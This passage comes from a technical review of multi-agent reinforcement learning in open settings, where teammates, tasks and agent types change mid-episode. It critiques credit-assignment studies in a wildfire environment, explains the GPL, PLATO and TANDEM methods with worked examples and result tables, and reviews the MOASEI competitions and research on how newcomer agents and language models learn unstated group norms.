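The size of this error depends on how often such departures happen. If robot 2 leaves at this point in one attempt out of ten and robot 1 notices, starting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3) = 8.37. The estimate should then fall slightly, and a lower learning rate would keep it near 8.37. If the departure was a one-off, the old value of 9 was correct.

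Robot 2's learning can go wrong too, since a robot that leaves early may get no reward for a fire it helped to put out. If robot 3 takes its place for the second step and the training program treats robot 2's departure as the end of its episode, the value of robot 2's spraying falls from 9 to 4.5 even though the fire goes out. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, note that temporary absence also causes trouble, because it is hard to trace rewards across the gap in the returning agent's history.

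The structural part also changes with the team. One measure of an agent's contribution is the difference reward, the team's reward minus what it would have been without that agent. When two robots fight the large fire, each contributes 10, because the fire would have burned out if either had been missing. If a third robot joins them, each contributes 0, because any two would have been enough, even though the first two are doing exactly what they did before.

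### Most teams are rare

Suppose a group has ten robots, and each is present 90% of the time, independently of the others. The full team is present in 35% of steps, and teams missing one or two robots account for another 58%. The other 968 possible teams share the remaining 7%, so in 100,000 steps they occur an average of about seven times each. If each robot present could be either of two types, there would be 59,049 possible teams instead of 1,024.

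What a network learns with one team partly carries over to similar teams, so it does not have to learn about each one from scratch. This carryover helps least when the missing robot was the only one that could do a particular task, such as reaching the north ridge.

### The wildfire environment and the 2025 study

Saleh Abadi and Soh tested how openness affects learning in the wildfire environment from the MOASEI competition. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes the environment's rules. At each step an agent either fights a nearby fire or does nothing, and fires can spread to neighbouring cells. The team loses 1 for each fire that burns out and gains $2^k$ for each one it extinguishes, where $k$ is the number of agents the fire requires. The episode ends when no fire is left.

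The study used a 3-by-3 grid with three stationary agents and two medium fires. Saleh Abadi and Soh chose DQN to represent temporal credit assignment and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, to represent structural credit assignment. During training, MAPPO estimates returns with a critic that has access to the whole state, but the agents act without the critic afterwards. The researchers trained both methods for 160,000 episodes under each of five conditions, then evaluated the resulting policies in 250 runs.

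| Openness | What changed during an episode | Average reward | Training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Highest | Smooth decline |
| Agent | Agents stood idle to refill or repair | Much lower | Volatile for DQN, erratic for MAPPO |
| Task | Fires grew or shrank, and new ones appeared | Lower still | Volatile for DQN, slightly steadier than under agent openness for MAPPO |
| Type | Equipment degraded or recovered, which changed range, capacity and power | Lower than with no openness, but by less | Moderately noisy for MAPPO |
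| All three | All of the above | Lowest | The most unstable for DQN, erratic for MAPPO |

The text of the paper ranks the average rewards without stating their values. It reports that learning took around 1.2 times as long to converge under openness. Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that openness directly causes errors in credit assignment, citing the lower rewards and unstable losses as evidence.

### Did credit errors cause the drop?

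The open conditions may simply have been harder. In the 2025 competition, a hand-written rule that always fights the smallest fire averaged 5.23 in one test configuration and −0.34 in another that was much more open. A team that did nothing scored −2.54 and −6.00 in the same two configurations. Neither rule learns, so misassigned credit can't explain why both did worse in the more open configuration.

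Openness can also raise rewards. In the PLATO experiments by Saleh Abadi and colleagues, the closed condition on a 3-by-3 grid had four fires worth 2 each, so no team could earn more than 8. Their method earned 8.00 there, and 7.52, 112.83 and 80.53 in three open conditions. In the two high-scoring conditions, new fires kept igniting and some were worth more. In their TANDEM experiments, MAPPO averaged 42.4 in a closed wildfire condition, 251.5 in an open one and 315.3 in a more open one. These experiments don't contradict the 2025 study, because they used different rewards and episode lengths. But they show that a team's raw reward depends heavily on the number of fires, so it is poor evidence about credit assignment.

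The 2025 study's model of absence limits what it can show about openness. Absent agents stayed in the simulation but did nothing, padding kept the inputs at a fixed size, and no new agent ever joined. The study therefore tested temporary absence within a known team of three, although its discussion of the results also refers to turnover. It could hardly test the effect of rare teams either, because three agents have only eight possible active sets. Saleh Abadi and Soh call padding and masking a workaround and expect much worse performance when the number of agents has no limit. They may well be right, and if so, the study understates the harm from openness, even if it overstates the role of credit errors.

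The noisy losses are weak evidence too, because DQN's loss is based on the squared temporal-difference error, which can be large even when every estimate is correct. Suppose spraying the half-extinguished fire gives a reward of 10 in nine attempts out of ten, and 0 in the other because robot 2 has left without the learner seeing it. The correct value is 9, but a learner with this estimate still has errors of 1 and −9, and an average squared error of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. In a closed environment, the reward would always be 10 and the loss could fall to zero. A higher and noisier loss may therefore mean only that returns have become harder to predict.

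The TANDEM experiments measured this loss of predictability. An estimate based on what one agent can observe accounted for 90% of the variation in returns in the closed condition and 78% in the open one. Part of the difference may arise because only the open condition hid teammates' suppressant levels.

MAPPO is also an awkward choice for testing structural credit assignment. In the TANDEM paper, which has the same first author, Saleh Abadi and colleagues write that a critic given only the state, like MAPPO's, stabilises learning but does not resolve credit among agents. If so, MAPPO would have this weakness in a closed environment too. The figure of 1.2 depends on the definition of convergence. If convergence means that rewards have settled, it will take longer when rewards vary more between episodes, even if the agents learn just as fast. For this reason, the PLATO experiments measured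 the average return of saved policies over many test episodes.

A better comparison would use a relative score, like those in the last section, with the best achievable return in each condition as the benchmark. Since returns can be negative here, the score could be

$$\frac{\text{learned return} - \text{idle return}}{\text{best return} - \text{idle return}} .$$

Suppose that in the closed condition an idle team gets a return of −2, the best team gets 8 and the trained team gets 7. In the open condition, the idle team gets −5, the best team gets 4 and the trained team gets 3.1. The trained team's return has fallen by more than half, but in both conditions it achieves 90% of the possible improvement over the idle team, so the lower return does not reflect worse learning. On a grid this small, a planner given the rules but not future events could probably provide the best return. The PLATO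 paper derives an upper bound for wildfire, but this bound leaves out the time agents spend refilling, so the best achievable return may be well below it.

If the score did fall, any of the four problems above could be the cause. To test for credit errors, an experimenter could rerun the simulation from the same point without one agent's action, measure how much the return changes, and train the agents on these measured contributions. If the gap then closed, credit errors would be the likely cause. Saleh Abadi and Soh ran neither control, so their results support only the narrower claim that two standard methods with padding earned less and trained less smoothly in these open conditions.

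### Fixed policies and continued learning

An agent that has finished training no longer has to assign credit or avoid forgetting. It can still respond to a departure if its inputs show who is present. Saleh Abadi and colleagues give an example in the PLATO paper with three agents, one large fire that needs all of them, and two smaller fires that need one agent each. When one agent leaves, the other two can switch to the smaller fires immediately, without retraining. But a fixed policy fails when the team or partner is unlike those in its training.

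Some of the loss after a departure comes from having fewer agents to do the work, not from the policy. Saleh Abadi and Soh cite a 2020 study by Wakilpoor and colleagues in which a mapping task took about 50% longer after the loss of one agent and nearly three times as long after the loss of two. They take this as a failure of coordination, but if the team began with three agents, even perfectly coordinated agents would have slowed down by roughly this much.

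An agent that keeps learning can adjust to a new team, but it can also forget how to work with the old one. Suppose robot 1 has a single estimate of 10 for the large fire when robot 2 leaves. With a learning rate of 0.1, 12 failures bring the estimate down to 2.8, and robot 1 switches to the small fire. After robot 2 returns, one success would raise the estimate to 3.5, enough to switch back, but robot 1 has to try the large fire first. If it does so at random in 5% of steps, its first try will take 20 steps on average. If robot 2 also tries the large fire in only 5% of steps, they will both be there only once in 400 steps on average.

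The network uses the same weights for every team, so long training with one team can overwrite what it learned with another. Giving the network information about who is present reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Learning is also harder when incumbents and entrants all learn at once. Suppose fires of both sizes keep appearing, and an incumbent and an entrant each go to the kind of fire they last saw the other fight. If the incumbent starts at the large fire and the entrant at the small one, they swap places at every step, so they never meet and earn 3 per step instead of 10. If the incumbent stayed at the large fire, the entrant would join it at the next step. With several incumbents, each also adjusts to the others, so the entrant is adapting to a team whose habits are still changing.

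The 2025 study can't show how much forgetting or mutual adaptation matters after training, because Saleh Abadi and Soh stopped the learning before they evaluated the policies. They also trained separate policies for each condition. Testing the closed-condition policies in the open conditions would have shown how much performance a fixed policy loses when it faces changes that were absent from its training. Training those policies further in the open conditions would have shown how much of that loss they could recover.

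## Which learning methods cope with changing teammates?

The wildfire study in the last section used standard methods with padded inputs, and no new agent ever joined. Other researchers have designed networks that accept any number of teammates and, in some cases, estimate what kind of agent each one is. This work began in 2021 with graph-based policy learning (GPL), which Rahman and colleagues based on the open stochastic Bayesian game and describe as the first algorithm for open ad hoc teamwork. As in that game, there is one learner, and its teammates follow fixed policies.

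### How graph-based policy learning works

GPL infers the teammates' types, predicts their actions, and then values the learner's own options.

It infers types with an LSTM, a neural network with a memory that changes at every step. The network takes in each agent's features, such as its position, and information about the rest of the state. Its memory of an agent serves as that agent's type, a list of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. The program deletes this memory when the agent leaves and starts each newcomer with a memory of zeros, so it treats a robot that returns from refilling as a new agent.

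GPL predicts teammates' actions with a graph neural network, which treats the agents as points in a graph and passes information between them. The network outputs a probability for every action each teammate could take. It trains on the teammates' actual choices, because the learner can observe them.

GPL then estimates the learner's return for a joint action $a$ in state $s$ as a sum of one term per agent and one term per pair of agents:

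$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{j} Q^j(a^j) + \sum_{j<k} Q^{jk}(a^j, a^k) .$$

Here $Q^j$ is agent $j$'s own contribution to the learner's return, and $Q^{jk}$ is what $j$ and $k$ add by acting together. The terms also depend on the state and the agents' types.

The learner can't choose its teammates' actions, so it averages over the predictions. If $q_j(a^j)$ is the predicted probability that teammate $j$ takes action $a^j$, the value of the learner's own action $a^i$ is

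$$\bar Q(s,a^i) = Q^i(a^i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{a^j} q_j(a^j)\left[Q^j(a^j) + Q^{ij}(a^i,a^j)\right] + \sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \ne i}} \sum_{a^j,a^k} q_j(a^j)\, q_k(a^k)\, Q^{jk}(a^j,a^k) .$$

Rahman and colleagues considered a more optimistic rule, in which the learner takes its own action from the best joint action. They rejected it because the teammates may not take theirs.

### One action with two teammates, then three

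Suppose robot 1 is the learner and can either spray a wide fire or wait. Each robot that sprays uses water, which lowers the return by 1, and each pair that sprays together raises it by 4. Robot 2 behaves like a helper, so GPL predicts a 0.9 probability that it will spray. Robot 3 behaves like a fee collector, so its predicted probability is 0.1.

| Terms | Robot 1 sprays | Robot 1 waits |
|---|---|---|
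| Robot 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Robot 2, including its pair with robot 1 | 0.9 × (−1 + 4) = 2.7 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Robot 3, including its pair with robot 1 | 0.1 × (−1 + 4) = 0.3 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 |
| The pair of robots 2 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Value | 2.36 | −0.64 |

Robot 1 should spray. Now robot 4, which nobody has seen act, joins. If half of the newcomers in training were helpers and half were fee collectors, a well-trained network would predict a 0.5 probability that it sprays. Robot 4 and its pair with robot 1 add 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the value of spraying. Its pairs with robots 2 and 3 add 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8 and 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2. The total rises to 5.86.

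Robot 4 adds four terms to the sum, but GPL can calculate them with its existing networks and needs no new parameters. One network produces all the single terms and another produces all the pair terms, both from the type vectors of the agents involved. The calculation also stays manageable as the team grows. With ten robots and three actions each, the learner's nine teammates have 19,683 joint actions, but the sum has only 10 single terms and 45 pair terms.

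The formula multiplies teammates' probabilities, which assumes that they choose independently. Suppose robots 2 and 3 come from the same squad and always act together, spraying half the time. The true probability that both spray is 0.5, but GPL would use 0.25. This error doesn't affect robot 1's immediate choice, because robots 2 and 3 as a pair add the same amount whether robot 1 sprays or waits. But it distorts the estimated value of the state, which GPL uses in training.

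The restriction to pairs is more serious. In the earlier example, a large fire is worth 10 if at least two robots fight it. To assign 0 to one robot and 10 to any two, GPL must set each pair term to 10. Three robots form three pairs, so GPL would value them at 30, although the fire is still worth 10. No choice of single and pair terms fits all these cases. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction can lower the learner's return under some reward functions.

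### Learning from what teammates do

GPL trains its value networks on the joint action the agents took. It moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the learner's best next action. This helps with the credit problem from the last section. If robots 2 and 3 put out a fire while robot 1 waits, ordinary Q-learning raises robot 1's value for waiting. GPL can instead assign the reward to robots 2 and 3 as a pair.

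Because all agents share value networks, the learner can also benefit from its teammates' experience. In FortAttack, one of the test games, defenders shoot attackers who are trying to reach a fort. A beginner rarely hits anyone, so it rarely receives the reward that would teach it to shoot. With GPL, a hit by another defender raises the value of shooting for the learner too. Rahman and colleagues found that their learner's accuracy improved faster than that of the other methods. They also found a correlation of 0.85 between the learner's return and the value it gave to a defender shooting an attacker within range. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the measurements came from different stages of training, and many things improve together during training.

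### The 2021 experiments

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in three games:

- In level-based foraging, agents on an 8-by-8 grid collect objects, some of which need several agents. An episode lasts up to 50 steps.
- In Wolfpack, hunters on a 10-by-10 grid catch prey that have learned to flee. A catch needs at least two hunters next to the prey, and a hunter that gets there alone loses 0.5.
- In FortAttack, the learner earns 10 if the defenders hold the fort for 200 steps and loses 10 if an attacker gets in.

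Some teammates in foraging and Wolfpack followed hand-written rules, and others used previously trained policies. Some hunters moved at random, for example, while others waited for other hunters before approaching the prey. In Wolfpack, a teammate stayed for 25 to 35 steps and was then away for 15 to 25 steps. Both periods were shorter in foraging. Agents in FortAttack left when an opponent shot them and returned later. Each arriving teammate had a type drawn at random from the same pool in training and in testing.

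Teams had up to three agents in training and up to five in testing. The test therefore covered larger teams than the learner had seen, but not new types. The average returns in testing, over eight training runs, were:

| | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, always taking the best-valued action | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| GPL, favouring better actions at random | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
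| Graph network with predicted actions as inputs | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network without predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Q-learning with padded inputs | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
| DGN | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

A graph network alone is not enough to cope with changing teammates. In Wolfpack it did much worse than padded Q-learning, even though its input adjusts to the size of the team. Adding teammates' predicted actions as input helped a lot, and GPL's averaging helped further. In foraging the graph network did nearly as well as GPL, and only the version of GPL that chooses its actions at random was significantly better than all the single-agent baselines.

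The comparison was fair to the padded baseline in one respect, because Rahman and colleagues put each new teammate in a randomly chosen slot, so every slot received some training. They also tuned the training settings for padded Q-learning in foraging and Wolfpack, which should have favoured it. In FortAttack, padded Q-learning failed to learn with any settings they tried, so they tuned the settings for GPL and used them for every method, which may explain part of GPL's lead in that game.

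The low scores of MADDPG and DGN are less informative because both methods train a whole team together, but Rahman and colleagues tested one agent from the team with unfamiliar teammates from the pool. These agents did better with the partners they had trained with.

These are early results on small games. Later researchers have mostly extended such methods to different versions of the problem rather than beaten GPL on the original one. The main experiments for the 2026 methods described below did not include a comparison with GPL.

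### Hidden teammates and several learners

In 2023, Rahman and colleagues added a partially observable version, in which the learner also has to estimate what it can't see, including teammates that may be out of view. They tested several estimation methods. One keeps many guesses about the current situation and discards those that fit the observations badly. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that learns a compact summary from which it can reconstruct the important information.

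The method with many guesses was significantly better at tracking teammates it could not see, but the autoencoder earned higher returns. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's better estimates of the state and of the teammates' actions. For example, a learner that knows a robot is somewhere behind the smoke gains little if it can't tell which fire the robot is fighting. The autoencoder also coped better with teammates that had not appeared in training, which the 2021 test did not cover.

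GPL still trains only one agent. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) address a wider problem in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, where several learners share a team with agents they do not control. This problem includes ordinary ad hoc teamwork, which has one learner, and ordinary cooperative learning, in which every agent learns, as special cases.

Having several learners changes what each of them should do. Suppose robots 1 and 2 come from the same maker and trained together, while robot 3 is a stranger. The large fire is again worth 10 and the small one 3, and robot 3 will go to one or the other. Robots 1 and 2 can both take the large fire, or split up and rely on robot 3 to join the one at the large fire.

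| | Robot 3 is a helper (large fire 90% of the time) | Robot 3 is a fee collector (large fire 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots 1 and 2 both take the large fire | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Robots 1 and 2 split up | 12.0 | 4.0 |

A learner that treated the other as a stranger would lose the security of working with a partner whose policy it knows. But if the two learners worked only with each other, they would miss out on robot 3's help when it is useful. They need to agree on how to respond to robot 3, even though they may have seen different parts of its behaviour.

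### PLATO

PLATO (Pointer Learner for Agent and Task Openness), which Saleh Abadi and colleagues published in July 2026, trains the whole team and handles changing tasks as well as changing agents. All agents share one policy. Like MAPPO, PLATO uses a critic only in training. Its critic takes in the state as a graph that links agents to fires.

The policy has no fixed list of actions. It "points" to one of the fires that currently exist:

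1. For each feature of the agents, such as the amount of suppressant, it calculates the mean, variance, minimum and maximum over the team. These statistics take up the same space however many agents there are.
2. One network turns the statistics into a summary of the team, called the query. Another turns the features of each fire into a key. There is also a key for doing nothing.
3. The policy gives each key a score for how well it matches the query, and converts the scores into probabilities.

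Suppose the scores are 2 for a large fire, 1 for a small one and 0 for doing nothing. The conversion makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If a new fire appears with a score of 1.5, the policy gives it a probability of 29% without any change to the network, and the other three probabilities fall to 47%, 17% and 6%.

The summary can lose information. Two robots with full tanks have the same mean, variance, minimum and maximum tank level as three. The two teams will often differ in other features, such as position, but the statistics do not directly count the agents. Saleh Abadi and colleagues use four statistics rather than one to make such confusions less common.

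They tested PLATO in the wildfire environment against several simple rules and three learning methods: DGN; DICG, which learns which agents need to coordinate; and MOHITO, which was built for changing tasks. The table gives average returns over 150 episodes. It includes the better of two simple rules, one that always fights the weakest fire and one that always fights the strongest.

| Grid | What changed | PLATO | Best other learning method | Better rule |
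|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | Fires spread, and agents left to refill | 7.52 | 5.97 | 7.76 |
| 3 by 3 | New fires ignited, and refills could take longer | 112.83 | 59.75 | 70.36 |
| 3 by 3 | Both, with the slowest refills | 80.53 | 47.24 | 37.44 |
| 4 by 4 | Fires spread, and agents left to refill | 19.47 | 12.11 | 10.36 |
| 4 by 4 | New fires ignited, and refills could take longer | 228.81 | 128.63 | 161.24 |
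| 4 by 4 | Both, with the slowest refills | 149.35 | 74.39 | 80.64 |

PLATO's lead is large when new fires keep appearing. In four of the six conditions, a simple rule that ignores teammates did better than all three of the other learning methods.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues also tested trained policies on grids of a different size without retraining, with mixed results. After training on a 3-by-3 grid, PLATO led in all three open conditions on a 5-by-5 grid. But after training on a 2-by-3 grid, it earned 4.95 in the most open condition on a 3-by-3 grid, while DGN earned 27.16. A version of PLATO with memory earned 18.49 in the same test. Memory made no significant difference when the training and test grids were the same, so it may help only in unfamiliar conditions.

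These transfers changed the positions and the fires but kept the same team. Agents left only to refill, then returned. The experiments therefore show that PLATO copes with temporary absence and new tasks, but they do not test it with a new teammate.

### TANDEM

The critic in methods such as PLATO receives information that the agents won't have when they act. On the fire line, robot 1 might see robot 2 nearby but not how much water it has left. A critic with access to robot 2's water level would rate starting on the large fire highly when the tank is full and poorly when it is empty, but robot 1 can't learn to make this distinction because it observes the same thing in both cases.

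TANDEM, which Saleh Abadi and colleagues released in October 2026, addresses this by using one critic in two ways. The critic first estimates the return from the whole state, and then from only what a particular agent can see. Each estimate yields an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Call the advantage from the whole state $A^G$ and the one from the agent's local view $A^L$. TANDEM trains the agent on a mixture of the two:

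$$A = \chi A^G + (1-\chi) A^L, \qquad \chi = \tanh\left(\frac{\max(0, -A^G A^L)}{D}\right) ,$$

where $D$ measures how widely the products $A^G A^L$ vary across the training batch.

If both advantages have the same sign, $\chi$ is zero and the agent trains on the local advantage alone. Suppose instead that starting on the large fire has a local advantage of $A^L = 1$, but the critic's input shows that robot 2 is nearly out of water, so $A^G = -2$. If $D = 2$, then $\chi = \tanh(1) = 0.76$ and the mixture is about −1.28. Training then makes the action less likely, whereas training on $A^L$ alone would have made it more likely.

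Saleh Abadi and colleagues compared TANDEM with six other methods that use central information in training. There were nine conditions, three of them in wildfire, and TANDEM had the highest average return in eight. The other six conditions tested limited sight and noisy observations. The wildfire results, over 100 unseen episodes, were:

| | Closed | Open | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 48.0 | 290.1 | 306.6 |
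| MAPPO | 42.4 | 251.5 | 315.3 |
| COMA | 19.7 | 284.5 | 290.5 |
| TANDEM trained on the local view only | 48.0 | 272.6 | 309.8 |
| TANDEM trained on the whole-state view only | 48.0 | 288.0 | 298.0 |

MAPPO's lead in the more open condition was not statistically significant. In the open condition, TANDEM earned significantly more than the version that used only the local view, so central information helped there. But TANDEM did not do significantly better than the version that used only the whole-state view in any of the three conditions. The wildfire experiment therefore gives little evidence that mixing the two views is better than using central information throughout. In one of the tests of limited sight, the whole-state version did significantly better than TANDEM (9.10 against 6.91).

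TANDEM's advantage over MAPPO must come partly from something other than mixing the two views. In the closed condition the views agree, so mixing them has no effect, but TANDEM still earned 5.6 more than MAPPO. The methods' different network designs probably explain at least part of this difference.

Each figure comes from a single training run per method. The significance tests show that one trained policy was better than another across many episodes, but not that the method would win again if it were trained with a different random seed. Reinforcement learning results often vary a good deal between runs.

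Saleh Abadi and colleagues state that TANDEM needs no fixed list of agents. This is true of its critic, which can take any number of agents as input. But the policy they tested also receives an identifier with one position for each known agent, so a fourth robot joining a team of three would have no identifier. This did not matter in the wildfire task, where the same three robots left and returned.

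### The MOASEI competitions

The MOASEI competitions let outside teams try their own methods. They are only a partly independent check, because their organisers include the researchers who worked on PLATO and TANDEM and they use the same wildfire environment.

In 2025, eleven teams registered and four submitted entries. Patino and colleagues evaluated each entry 256 times in each of three configurations that the teams had not seen. In the wildfire track, which had changing agents and tasks, the total scores were:

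| Entry or rule | Total score |
|---|---|
| University of Tehran (convolutional network) | 11.41 |
| Markov Mayhem (graph network) | 11.36 |
| Rule: always fight the smallest fire | 11.35 |
| BIT Student (rules revised by a language model) | 7.71, with a crash in one configuration |
| Rule: always fight the largest fire | 4.98 |

The differences between the top three were not statistically significant. The two best learned policies therefore only matched a one-line rule, and a convolutional network designed for images did as well as a graph network.

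The smallest-fire rule may have been close to the best possible policy in these configurations, which would leave little room for learning to help. The PLATO results fit this explanation, since PLATO roughly tied with the weakest-fire rule on the 3-by-3 grid when fires only spread, and did far better when new ones kept igniting. The competition also ended an episode as soon as no fire was left, while the PLATO experiments always ran for 100 steps. A learned policy may need longer, busier episodes to show an advantage.

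The only entry in the 2025 network-defence track, from the team Zana Cyber, scored possible actions with a weighted formula. It totalled 1,516, against 1,374 for the best simple rule, but the difference was not significant in any of the three configurations. It repaired computers less often than the rules did and used nearly three times as many of its actions to check their condition. The network still deteriorated under every policy.

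Participation fell in 2026. According to the report on the *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, eight teams registered but only DLC submitted an entry, and only for the ride-sharing track. In that track, passengers appeared over time but the drivers stayed the same, so it tested how entries handled new tasks, not new agents. DLC's entry was also a planner rather than a learned policy, and it recalculated the drivers' routes whenever a passenger appeared.

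DLC completed 13.62 rides on average, compared with 15.38 for the best greedy rule. Passengers waited slightly less with DLC (24.1 steps against 25.5) but spent almost three times as long in the car (34.9 against 12.1). DLC completed fewer rides even though the teams had some chance to prepare, with three of the six test configurations available beforehand. The wildfire and network-defence tracks received no entries, so the 2025 results remain the latest competition evidence on changing agents.

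### What the methods assume about entrants

The word "open" covers quite different tests in these experiments:

| Method | Who learns | Who joins during an episode | How the others behave in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, 2021 | One agent | Agents from a pool of rules and trained policies | Like the pool used in training |
| GPL, 2023 | One agent | Agents that may be out of sight | Some tests include teammates not seen in training |
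| PLATO | The whole team | Team members back from refilling | According to the policy all agents share |
| TANDEM | The whole team | Team members back from refilling | According to the policy all agents share |

Of these methods, only GPL tries to infer how an unfamiliar agent behaves. The main version of PLATO has no memory, and its policy takes into account what the other agents have and where they are, but not what they have done. It would respond in the same way to a helper and a fee collector with the same equipment in the same place, however often the fee collector had ignored the large fire. The policy tested in TANDEM also uses only the current observation. This makes sense for a team with one shared policy, since there is nothing to learn about how a teammate behaves, but it would be a serious weakness if a squad from another maker arrived.

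GPL's predictions depend on which agents joined during training. In the earlier example, robot 1 gave the unknown robot 4 a 0.5 chance of spraying because half of the newcomers in training were helpers. If GPL were then used where nine out of ten newcomers are fee collectors, the right starting prediction would be 0.18, but the network would still give 0.5. Robot 1 would correct this prediction as it observed robot 4, provided that robot 4 behaved like a type from training. The pool of training partners therefore acts as the distribution of entrants that Fujimoto and colleagues asked for, even though GPL doesn't explicitly define it as one.

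The 2023 version of GPL also assumes that teammates share a common goal, though they may have other goals of their own. FortAttack includes hostile agents, and GPL learned to shoot them and stay out of their range. But the attackers form a separate team and follow strategies that also appeared in training. None of them joins the defenders, so the learner never has to decide whether a teammate is hostile.

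## How do entrants affect a group's conventions?

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group follow because the others do, such as driving on the left. A norm is a rule about what members may or must do, and groups often punish members who break it. An agent using the methods in the last section tries to predict what its teammates will do or to coordinate with them, but it doesn't learn what they will tolerate.

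Suppose that when two robots in a group meet on a narrow track, the one going uphill waits. Robots from another maker then join the group without knowing this rule. The robots can't communicate, so the newcomers have to work out the rule from what the incumbents do and what they punish. If enough newcomers keep to a different rule, the incumbents may switch to it.

### Learning a rule that nobody states

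*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether language models can learn such rules. A newcomer enters a grid world laid out as a café, shop or similar place, with six to ten agents in all. It has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everyone. An agent can break the norm, but it then gets a penalty and a red cross that everyone can see for one step. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on manners it learned in training.

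The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community and after each step writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then keeps its final belief and takes on new tasks, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it completes the task without a single violation. The success rates on familiar layouts were:

| Family of norms | Example | Number of norms | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
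|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by a certain door | 12 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | Visit a marked zone before sitting down | 11 | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 16 | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| Allocation | Some seats are only for one social group | 11 | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All | | 50 | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

The totals were slightly lower on unfamiliar layouts, at 51.3%, 40.7% and 16.7%. Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% on familiar layouts. DQN, trained from scratch for a million steps on each norm, scored at most 12.7%.

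GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The tasks were not the main obstacle, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals.

People's score of 88.0% counts only the best performance observed on each of 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, an average of four people per norm. If each person simply passed or failed, with a 41% chance of passing, at least one of four people would pass 88% of the time. People can therefore learn these norms, but a typical person may not do better than Opus 5.

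The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and little after that, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another social group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but it revised its belief only after it received a penalty itself.

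An entrant that learns this way has to break the group's conventions to learn them, so even a benign one can make the incumbents worse off. In NormGym, the other agents took longer to reach their goals and earned less when the entrant was a weaker model.

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 norms, both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, which would be seven of 51 episodes. The model still hardly ever revised its beliefs after watching others, so the training doesn't seem to have fixed the main weakness.

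Norms may be harder for a newcomer to learn in real groups than in NormGym, where punishment is immediate and public and the norm never changes. The other agents in NormGym also follow fixed scripts, so the newcomer can't influence the norm, and no later newcomer has to learn it from this one.

### How a norm outlives its founders

When members keep leaving, a norm survives only if newcomers learn it before everyone who knows it has left. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn norms mainly from other agents' compliance, the evidence that the language models neglected. Each learner assumes that all the others know the same norms and pursue their own interests within them. If another agent passes up something it would be expected to want, the learner infers that a norm may be the reason.

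Let $\nu$ be a possible norm and $P_t(\nu)$ the learner's belief in it at step $t$. After seeing the others take actions $a$ in state $s$, with history $h$, the learner updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\, P_t(\nu) .$$

Here $\pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)$ is the probability of those actions if $\nu$ is in force. The probability of each agent's action is proportional to $e^{Q^\nu(s,a)}$, where $Q^\nu$ is the value of the action to an agent that knows the norm and wants to comply. The learner updates its belief in each norm separately because the exact calculation would have to cover every possible combination of norms.

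Suppose a robot can refill at a north pond, worth 2, or at a south pond that is further away and worth 1. A possible norm forbids the north pond, and breaking it subtracts 3 from the value of going there. Without the norm, the formula gives a robot a 27% chance of going south. With the norm, the value of going north falls to −1 and the chance of going south rises to 88%. A newcomer can therefore learn the norm by watching other robots, without breaking it or seeing any punishment. If it starts with a belief of 0.1 that the norm exists, seeing one robot go south raises that belief to 0.27. After five such trips, its belief is 0.98. If it then sees a robot go north, its belief falls to 0.87.

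Oldenburg and Tan placed one learner among three experienced agents that picked apples and cleaned a river under five norms. After 300 steps the learner had acquired 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. This suggests that it had learned roughly four real norms and nine that nobody was following. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For instance, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so learners never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden.

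To test whether norms pass to new agents, Oldenburg and Tan ran groups of six agents, two in each of three roles. Three agents knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a novice took over its role. The runs covered three generational cycles. The agents' ages were staggered, so with a lifespan of 50 steps the group replaced a member about every eight steps. Even at this pace, the group kept its prohibition on picking too many apples.

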